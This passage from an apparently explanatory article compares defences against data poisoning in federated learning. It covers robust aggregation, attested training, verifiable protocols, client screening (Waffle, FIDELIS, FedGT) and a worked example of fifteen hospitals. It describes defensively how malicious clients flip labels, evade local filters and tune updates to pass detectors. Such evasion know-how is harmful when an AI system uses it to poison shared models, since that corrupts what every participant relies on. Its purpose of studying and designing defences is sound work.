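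A rule is ρ-robust if the distance from its output to the average of the honest updates is always at most ρ times the distance from that average to the farthest honest update. The server has no way to identify the honest clients, so ρ can't be arbitrarily small. Peng and colleagues prove that ρ must be at least δ/(1 − 2δ) or 1, whichever is smaller, and that no ρ-robust rule exists once half the clients are poisoned.

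The mean of all updates is (1 − δ) times the honest mean plus δ times the poisoned mean, so it differs from the honest mean by at most δA.

Over many rounds, these differences leave an error that more training doesn't remove. The theorem measures it by the average squared size of the gradient of the honest clients' loss, which would be zero if the model had settled at a point where no small change helped. The remaining error is at most of the order

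ρ²ξ² for a ρ-robust rule, and δ²A² for the mean.

Peng and colleagues also prove a lower bound: any method that treats clients alike because it can't tell which are poisoned has, in some cases, an error at least on the order of δ² min(A², ξ²). If A is at most on the order of ξ, the mean matches this bound for any share of poisoned clients.

With one poisoned client in ten, δ is 0.1 and ρ is at least 0.125. The hidden constants in the two upper bounds are the same, so the mean has a better guarantee than even the best possible robust rule whenever A is less than 1.25ξ. With three poisoned clients in ten, that threshold rises to 2.5ξ.

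The paper's title overstates its theorem. When few clients are poisoned and A is close to ξ, the error with the trimmed mean is of the same order as with the plain mean. The trimmed mean's bound, δ²ξ²/(1 − 2δ)², becomes much worse only as δ approaches one half. The method with the better guarantee also won't necessarily do better on every dataset.

The condition on A and ξ is also looser than it sounds. For softmax regression, a simple classifier, the proofs give an upper limit on A and, when each honest client has a class to itself, a lower limit on ξ. With ten classes and nine honest clients whose inputs are similar in size to the poisoned client's, these limits allow A to be nearly eight times ξ. In the experiments, however, A and ξ were close when the data was most uneven.

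### What the experiments found

Peng and colleagues used ten clients, one of them poisoned. The poisoned client changed every label b to 9 − b, or to whichever label the current global model gave the lowest probability. They trained softmax regression and a small neural network on handwritten digits, and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

They compared the mean with the trimmed mean, centred clipping, FABA and LFighter. Centred clipping shortens updates that lie far from the previous round's result. FABA, like the trimmed mean, discards outliers, and LFighter clusters the gradients to find signs of flipped labels.

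When every client had a random share of the data, the mean was clearly the worst choice for softmax regression, while nearly all the rules did well for the two neural networks. With moderately uneven data, FABA and LFighter were best for softmax regression, and on CIFAR-10 the mean was among the best along with them. When each client had one class to itself, every rule did worse than training without an attack, but the mean was best in all the experiments, and the trimmed mean failed on the neural networks.

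The last result comes from an extreme arrangement. If the poisoned client is the only one with images of sevens and labels them all as twos, no rule can recover the correct label from the other clients, so the comparison depends largely on how well each rule preserves the nine honest clients' classes.

Another test varied how unevenly the data was split and how many labels the poisoned client flipped. In the most uneven split, the mean performed best at every flipping rate, including zero, so part of its advantage is unrelated to poison. Robust rules discard useful information from unusual clients even when no one is attacking.

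Peng and colleagues recommend the mean when data differs enough between clients, or when the harm from flipped labels is comparable to those differences. These conditions would be hard for a server to check, because measuring A and ξ requires knowing which clients are honest. The theorem also doesn't cover whether a backdoor works, since it concerns error only on the honest clients' data.

The experiments also suggest that a complexity-based screen would pass every batch on the most thoroughly poisoned client, one that changes every label b to 9 − b. This change only renames the classes. Samples that shared a label still share one, so F1, N1, N3 and L2 don't change, and the nearest-neighbour rule has nothing to correct. Detecting this poison requires an outside reference, such as verified samples or other clients' data. When data is evenly split among clients, robust aggregation can provide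 that reference, because the poisoned client's update stands out from the others.

If a client has flipped only some of its labels, screening its data and then combining client updates with the plain mean should work well. A client's gradient is the average over its samples, so removing most of the mislabeled samples shrinks their effect almost in proportion. For a client with 1,000 samples, 100 of them flipped, removing 86 of the flipped samples reduces the poisoned share from 10% to about 1.5%. The server can then average the updates without discarding unusual clients.

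### The same question without a server

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) extended their earlier result to networks in which clients exchange models directly with their neighbours. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* compares robust rules with a weighted mean, in which each client averages its neighbours' models using fixed weights.

In such a network, one client in ten may be poisoned overall, but one in three among a particular client's neighbours. Let δ_max be the largest poisoned share that any honest client faces, counting the client itself among its neighbours. If the data is uneven enough for A and ξ to be of the same order, the error is of the order δ_max²ξ² with the best robust rules in the class studied, and δ²ξ² with the weighted mean. So the weighted mean does better whenever the poisoned share is higher in some neighbourhood than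 in the network as a whole.

The experiments used ten clients, one of them poisoned, and three network shapes. In the first network, δ_max was 1/9, barely above δ = 1/10. The weighted mean was among the best rules there on the most uneven data, but FABA and a similar rule, IOS, were better on moderately uneven data. In the second network, the honest clients were connected only through the poisoned one. Most of the robust rules lost a lot of accuracy on the most uneven data, and the weighted mean did best.

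The third network had a δ_max of 1/3 and few links between honest clients. The weighted mean was again best on the most uneven data, but robust rules such as IOS did better when the data was evenly split. The extension therefore supports the original result, including its limit, but it comes from the same team and tests the same kind of flipping, so it isn't independent confirmation.

### Direct comparisons are rare

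To choose between a data filter and robust aggregation, we would want to test both under the same attack, with the same clients and data, but few published tests do this. *FedNIA* (2025) divides the field into server-side and client-side defences, and most comparisons cover only one kind. All 17 defences that Zhang and colleagues tested act on client updates, and none filters data before training. Peng and colleagues mention data sanitization but don't test it.

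Two recent studies of data filters included server-side defences. Zhao and colleagues compared ProtegoFed with server rules, and Wehbi and colleagues compared FL-PBM with RDFL and LPSF. Both teams tested their own filters, and all the attacks were backdoors. Neither study tested a filter with a batch stage, so they don't show how a staged screen compares with the median, Krum or FLTrust.

The figures for FLTrust and FL-PBM come from separate studies and aren't directly comparable. The FLTrust figures are averages over seven attacks, some of which manipulate the update itself, while the FL-PBM figures are for triggers in poisoned images. The studies also differ in their models, clients and amounts of poison.

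The table therefore compares how the defences work, not how well they perform. The entries for the staged screen assume that its first stage uses complexity measures.

| Defence | Information it uses | Whom it must trust | Where the computation falls | What a false positive costs | Poison it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged screen | The client's own samples and labels | The client, to run it, and whoever trained the detector | On each client, once for a fixed dataset | Clean samples, often from rare groups | Lone samples in large batches, most clean-label poison, consistently renamed classes |
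| Median or trimmed mean | Every client's value for each parameter | The server, and a majority of the clients in each round | On the server, every round | An unusual client's influence on a parameter | Poison spread over most clients, and harmful updates with no extreme values |
| Krum | Distances between whole updates | The server, and a majority of the clients in each round | On the server, every round, growing with the square of the number of clients | An unusual client's entire update | Poison spread over most clients, and harmful updates close to honest ones |
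| FLTrust | Client updates and a small clean dataset | The server and its dataset | On the server, which also trains in every round | Influence of clients whose data the server's dataset doesn't represent | Poison that barely changes an update's direction |
| Plain mean | The average update | Every client not to send an extreme update | On the server, with very little work | Nothing, since it rejects no one | Any poison, though wrong labels can do only limited damage |

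## When the client itself may be malicious

An honest client with contaminated data wants its screen to work. A malicious client doesn't, and it controls the computer that the screen runs on. It can evade the screen in three ways:

- It can skip the filter and claim to have run it.
- It can run the filter and alter the output, for instance by putting rejected samples back into the training data.
- It can filter honestly and then send a false update, which didn't come from training on the filtered data.

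A more accurate filter prevents none of these. The server has to either make the client run the agreed software or check something the client sends.

### Running the filter in protected hardware

Wehbi and colleagues assume that FL-PBM runs in a trusted execution environment, where a malicious client can't tamper with it. The server still needs evidence that the right program is running there, which the processor provides through remote attestation. The server first sends the processor a fresh random number, so the client can't reuse an old response. The processor computes a fingerprint of the program in the protected area, then signs the fingerprint and the random number with a key tied to the chip. The server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the agreed filter.

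This prevents the client from skipping the filter, as long as the server refuses updates from clients without a valid report. But if the filter passes its output to ordinary software outside the protected area, the client can still restore the rejected samples or send a false update. To prevent both, local training must also run inside the protected area, and the processor must sign the finished update. Training takes far more memory and computation than filtering, so this may be impractical on small devices.

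Attestation can show which program the client ran, but it can't show that a photograph is genuine or that its label is right. The client still chooses the data that goes in, so it could supply poison designed to pass the filter. Attestation also depends on the chip having no flaw that its owner can exploit.

Attested training is still a large gain, because a client that could otherwise send any update can only poison its data. Peng and colleagues' results in favour of the plain mean depend on this limit.

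### Proving the work with cryptography

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that they did a computation correctly without revealing the private numbers in it. In principle, a client could prove that it ran the agreed filter and trained only on the samples that passed. The protocol in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* proves that the server did its work correctly, but not that the client filtered its data or trained only on what passed.

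Each client scales its update to a standard length and publishes a commitment to every number in it. A commitment hides a number but prevents the client from changing it later. For a number w, the commitment is wG + oH, where G and H are public points on an elliptic curve and o is a random number. Anyone can add the clients' commitments to get a commitment to the sum of their updates, without seeing any individual update.

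The server sees the updates and proves that it correctly compared each one with the sum of all the updates, kept those whose cosine similarity reached a public threshold, and averaged them. The proof hides which clients the server rejected, so an attacker can't use rejections to learn how close to the threshold its updates can get.

The client's only proof is optional, and it shows that the committed update has the standard length. This prevents none of the three evasions, since the client could have produced the update by any method. As written, the proof doesn't limit the client's influence either, because the client commits separately to the update's original length and the server multiplies by that length in the final average. The researchers mention an earlier system, RiseFL, that does verify constraints on each update.

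The server's similarity check gives some protection against a harmful update, regardless of how the client produced it. In tests on handwritten characters with 10% to 40% malicious clients, the check classified every client correctly when the malicious ones flipped labels at random. Across three datasets and six attacks, none of them backdoors, the model lost an average of 2.7 percentage points of accuracy with the check, compared with 2.8 with the median and 4.1 with Krum.

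The table gives the estimated time in seconds for one round on a rented cloud server.

| Clients | Model parameters | Server's proof | Checking it | Length proof, per client | Checking all length proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100,000 | 108 | 9 | 16 | 17 |
| 100 | 1 million | 147 | 86 | 156 | 168 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 359 | 84 | 16 | 168 |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 1,803 | 842 | 156 | 1,682 |

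Proving a client's training would take much more computation than the server's proof. For 100 clients, the server's proof covers roughly 200 multiplications per parameter, because each update needs one for the similarity and one for the average. A single training pass over 1,000 samples takes about 3,000 per parameter in a simple fully connected network. Training and filtering also involve many comparisons, which take a lot of computation to prove. As with protected hardware, the proof would not show whether the data was genuine.

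### Screening whole clients before training

The server can also ask each client for a summary of its data and make the decision itself. Licciardi, Leo and Carbone (2026), in *Wavelet Scattering Transform and Fourier Representation for Offline Detection of Malicious Clients*, propose a detector of this kind called Waffle. The server trains it before federated learning begins:

1. It collects public images of the same type, size and number of colour channels as the clients' images. They don't have to show the same classes.
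2. It adds noise or blur of random severity to about half of them, then divides the images among imaginary clients, half with clean images and half with damaged ones.
3. It reduces each imaginary client's images to one list of numbers and trains a classifier to separate the two groups.

Each real client then computes the same kind of list from its own images and sends it to the server. The server excludes any client that the classifier flags.

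To compute the list, a client finds the r directions along which its images vary most. Call these directions v₁ to v_r, and the variance along them λ₁ to λ_r. The client combines them into one image-like summary:

x̂ = Σ (λᵢ / Σλⱼ) vᵢ

If three directions have variances of 6, 3 and 1, their weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The client then applies one of two transforms to the summary. The Fourier transform separates the summary into waves of different frequencies, which helps because noise adds fine detail and blur removes it. The wavelet scattering transform compares the summary with short waves of several sizes and directions, takes absolute values, repeats the process and averages over nearby positions. The wavelet version is less affected by small shifts and distortions, and is harder to turn back into an image, which matters because the list leaves the client.

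Licciardi and colleagues tested Waffle with 40% and 90% malicious clients. With 90%, every client that the wavelet version flagged was malicious, on all three image datasets, though flagging everyone would have been right 90% of the time. The result does show that the detector doesn't need an honest majority, since it learned what damaged data looks like from public images. The wavelet version also detected malicious clients almost perfectly when they blacked out half of each image in small blocks, an attack it hadn't trained on.

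A test on text was less successful. The team scrambled and added noise to the word representations on 40 of 100 clients. The detector flagged no honest clients, but its F1 score of 0.73 implies that it found only about 23 of the 40. Excluding the flagged clients raised the model's accuracy from 38.5% to 42.7%, compared with 44.8% without an attack.

Excluding a client also discards its good data. Licciardi and colleagues calculate when exclusion is worthwhile if bad clients' updates are correct on average but vary more than honest ones. With m bad clients and h honest ones, removing the bad clients makes the average update more precise only if their variance is more than (2 + m/h) times that of the honest clients. If 40 of 100 clients are bad, the threshold is about 2.7 times. If the bad updates are wrong on average, removing them also removes a bias, whatever their variance.

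Waffle can't detect label flipping, because the summary a client sends doesn't depend on its labels. Licciardi and colleagues leave backdoors to future work, and the attacks they test damage all of a malicious client's images, so the results don't show whether Waffle would detect a client that poisoned only 1% of its images.

The server still has to trust the client to compute the list from its real training data. A malicious client could compute the list from clean images, pass the check and then train on poison. So Waffle prevents none of the three evasions when a client controls its own software. It is more useful for finding honest clients with a faulty camera or sensor.

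### Checking updates after local training

A malicious client can send a false summary without weakening its attack, but it has to send a harmful update to damage the model. Checking updates can therefore catch a client that evaded its filter in any of the three ways, provided that the check can detect the harm.

*FIDELIS* (Carney, Dagher and colleagues, 2025) replaces the server with a blockchain, a record that the clients maintain together, and has the clients build a detector called a judge. Each client trains the starting model on public data and calculates nine statistics for the gradients in every batch: the mean, standard deviation, minimum, maximum, range, skew, kurtosis and two measures of overall size. It then calculates the mean, standard deviation, minimum, maximum and range of each statistic across batches, which gives 45 numbers.

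The client repeats this to produce many sets of 45 numbers and trains an isolation forest on them. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random and treats points that take few splits to separate from the rest as anomalies. The clients test each other's forests on held-back public data, vote in encrypted form and adopt the forest with the most votes. In every round, each client uses the public data to compute the 45 numbers for every update and applies the chosen forest to them. An update enters the average only if it gets more than half of the votes.

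The tests used photographs of cats and dogs, with 50, 100 or 150 clients. Malicious clients mislabeled 35% of their images, marking dogs as cats. When a quarter of the clients were malicious, from the sixth pass through the data onwards the judge found 95% to 100% of the harmful updates. Its F1 score was mostly 70% to 75%. If both ranges apply to the same rounds, only 54% to 62% of the updates it rejected were harmful, and with 100 clients it would have rejected 15 to 21 of the 75 honest ones in a round.

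The global model's accuracy stayed above 98% with up to 35% malicious clients. Carney and colleagues don't discuss how accurate an undefended model would have been on this fairly easy task, so it's hard to tell from this figure how much the judge helped.

FIDELIS doesn't require a trusted server, but every client sees every other client's update. Together, 100 clients run 10,000 update checks per round. The design assumes that malicious clients follow the protocol and are in the minority. A more serious weakness is that every client has the finished judge and the public data, so an attacker can test its update privately and adjust it until it passes.

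*FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) checks updates while keeping them private. It builds on secure aggregation, but puts clients in small overlapping groups and gives the server one total per group instead of a single total for everyone. As in Dorfman's scheme, a clean result clears everyone in a group, but the overlaps let the server identify suspects without a second round of tests.

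Suppose one group contains clients 1, 2 and 4, and another contains clients 2, 3 and 5. If only the first group tests positive, the second group's negative result clears client 2, leaving clients 1 and 4 as suspects. If both groups test positive, client 2 alone could be responsible, or each group could contain a different malicious client. The server needs to test more groups to tell which.

In FedGT's main experiments, 15 clients formed eight overlapping groups of four. The server tested each group's combined model on 100 trusted samples and reduced each model to a single number that captured the main differences between groups. It clustered the groups on these two values, treated the best-performing cluster as clean, and calculated how likely each client was to be malicious, assuming that 5% of group tests were wrong. One version of FedGT estimates the number of malicious clients and removes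 that many. The other uses a threshold that balances missed attackers against false alarms.

The malicious clients relabelled horses as deer in CIFAR-10, or melanomas as moles in ISIC2019, a collection of skin photographs. The table shows how often the final model made the attacker's chosen mistake. RFA is a robust rule that also works with secure aggregation. It approximates the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. The last column is for a server that is given the exact list of clients to remove.

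| Data and malicious clients | No defence | RFA | FedGT, estimated number | FedGT, threshold | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 3 of 15 | 17.6% | 11.1% | 4.3% | 4.9% | 3.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 5 of 15 | 38.4% | 25.2% | 18.6% | 5.3% | 3.7% |
| Skin photographs, 1 of 15 | 25.4% | 23.3% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 21.7% |
| Skin photographs, 5 of 15 | 38.7% | 38.5% | 22.7% | 17.7% | 20.0% |

The threshold version stopped the attack better when five clients were malicious, but it also removed more honest clients. On the skin photographs, its accuracy averaged equally over the classes was 54.9%, compared with 60.3% with no defence and 61.4% with the other version. When the attackers instead shifted every label by one class, RFA did better than FedGT on CIFAR-10 with five malicious clients.

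FedGT did better than perfect removal of the malicious clients in some of the skin tests. Xhemrishi and colleagues explain that it also removed honest clients whose unusual data biased the model. They count this as a benefit, but FedGT could also remove the only client with data on a rare condition.

The other clients give up some privacy so that the server can find malicious ones. The server learns as much as it would from secure aggregation among four clients instead of all 15. The test round requires about twice as much communication as an ordinary round, but the team ran it only once. If every group contains a malicious client, the server can't rule out any client as malicious. The arrangement of groups keeps the chance of this below 20% for up to five malicious clients.

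A client that controls its own software can still evade detection by behaving well in the test round and attacking later, or by sending a clean update to its groups and a poisoned one to the final average. In addition, FedGT can detect an attack only if the attack reduces performance on the trusted samples, which a backdoor with an unknown trigger may not do.

### Combining a local filter with a check on clients

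A local filter and a check on whole clients can each cover cases the other misses. In *Robust Federated Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Ovi and Gangopadhyay (2025) filter individual labels when most of a client's labels are right, and look for the affected clients when too many are wrong.

The local filter uses confident learning. The client splits its data into parts, for example five. For each part, it trains a model on the other parts and uses that model to predict labels for the part left out. It then sets a threshold for each class equal to the average probability that the models give that class for samples with that label.

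Suppose the threshold for "dog" is 0.80. If an image has the label "cat" but the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.85, the client treats the label as wrong and discards the image. If several classes pass their thresholds, the client uses the most probable one.

The filter detected wrong labels with over 88% accuracy on handwritten digits and 86% on pictures of clothing, with about 5% false positives. Ovi and Gangopadhyay say it works when up to about 35% of labels are flipped. Beyond that, the models learn too many wrong labels to correct them. Training several models on suspect data also takes far more computation than a fast batch test.

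To detect heavier poisoning, each client sends the server a compressed version of the network's internal values for every sample, along with the sample's label. The server compares where each class's samples cluster for different clients. In a demonstration with digits, one client had swapped the labels of zeros and ones, and its clusters for those two digits changed places. Another client had labelled pictures of vehicles as digits, and all its clusters were in the wrong place.

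This can catch a client that consistently renames its classes, which the complexity measures can't detect. But both parts of the defence depend on the client's honesty. A malicious client can skip the label filter and send internal values from clean data, so the combination doesn't prevent any of the three evasions.

The demonstration involved only two poisoned clients and clear-cut attacks, so it supports the idea but is a weaker measure of accuracy. In a larger test with 25 clients, five of them poisoned, the global model hadn't converged after 75 rounds. Without those five, it converged in 25 rounds when the data was evenly split and 40 when it wasn't.

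The server receives a label for every sample, so it would learn at least how many patients a hospital had with each diagnosis. This holds even if the compressed values reveal nothing about the private data, as Ovi and Gangopadhyay say.

### Fifteen hospitals with a bad supplier and a doubtful member

Suppose 15 hospitals want to train a model to recognise melanoma, and each has 10,000 labelled photographs. Five of the hospitals each bought 400 of their photographs from the same supplier, which mislabelled 100 of each 400. These five hospitals are honest, even though 1% of their data is poison, but one of the other ten may be hostile.

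The five hospitals should first put the supplier's photographs in separate batches. With the mean-based batch test described earlier and random batches of 20, each hospital would remove only about 19 of its 100 mislabelled photographs. If the supplier's photographs fill 20 batches of their own, each of those batches contains five mislabelled photographs on average. About 92 of the 100 then reach the sample stage, where a test that catches 90% would remove about 83.

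The screen would discard about 24% of the supplier's photographs but only 0.25% of the others. This difference should lead each hospital to set aside all 400 of the supplier's photographs until a dermatologist has checked them. Each hospital would temporarily lose 300 correctly labelled photographs, about 3% of its clean data. If the five hospitals were excluded from training, the group would lose a third of its data.

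The hostile hospital can ignore this screen. If all 15 hospitals have suitable hardware, they can require attested filtering and training, which prevents all three evasions. The hostile hospital could still swap the labels "melanoma" and "mole" throughout its data, and if those are the only two classes, the complexity measures won't reveal the swap.

Waffle wouldn't detect the swap either, but it could find a hospital with a damaged camera before training starts. A hospital with an unusual but working camera might also look suspicious, so the group should inspect the equipment before excluding anyone. Ovi and Gangopadhyay's method should expose the swap if the hospital reports its real data, but sending a diagnosis for every photograph may break privacy rules. With FIDELIS, the hospitals would see one another's updates. At the false alarm rates estimated above, the judge would also reject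 three or four of the 14 honest hospitals in a round.

FedGT fits this group best because it keeps individual updates hidden and its test can reveal a drop in melanoma recognition. It works better after the local screen. If the supplier's errors were serious enough to affect the group tests, six hospitals would be harmful, which is more than the published grouping can handle, but screening could reduce that number to one.

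The trusted photographs need to include many melanomas. If 20 of the 100 were melanomas, each one would change the measured recognition rate by five percentage points. Even with many melanomas, a single malicious client may be hard to detect. In the skin experiments, the undefended model mistook melanomas for moles 25.4% of the time with one malicious client and 25.9% of the time with none.

The hospitals also have to decide how often to test. They know when a test is happening because they have to send updates for their groups, so the hostile one could behave well in that round. Testing in every round would prevent this but roughly triple the communication, from 15 uploads per round to 47. Without protected hardware, the hostile hospital could still send different updates to its groups and to the final average.

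The choice of aggregation rule also depends on the hardware. With attested training, the plain mean is reasonable, since the hostile hospital can only poison its data. Without attested training, the hospitals need a way to limit the size of each update. The median is hard to combine with secure aggregation, so they would need a compatible rule such as RFA, or a proof that each update is within a limit.

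If the hospitals distrust the server more than one another, they could use the protocol in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*. For a model with a million parameters, making and checking the server's proofs over 40 rounds would take about 2.6 hours at the speed estimated for 100 clients, and probably less for 15. But the server would see every hospital's update, which FedGT is meant to prevent. Neither design both hides the updates from the server and lets the hospitals check its work, so they would have to choose.
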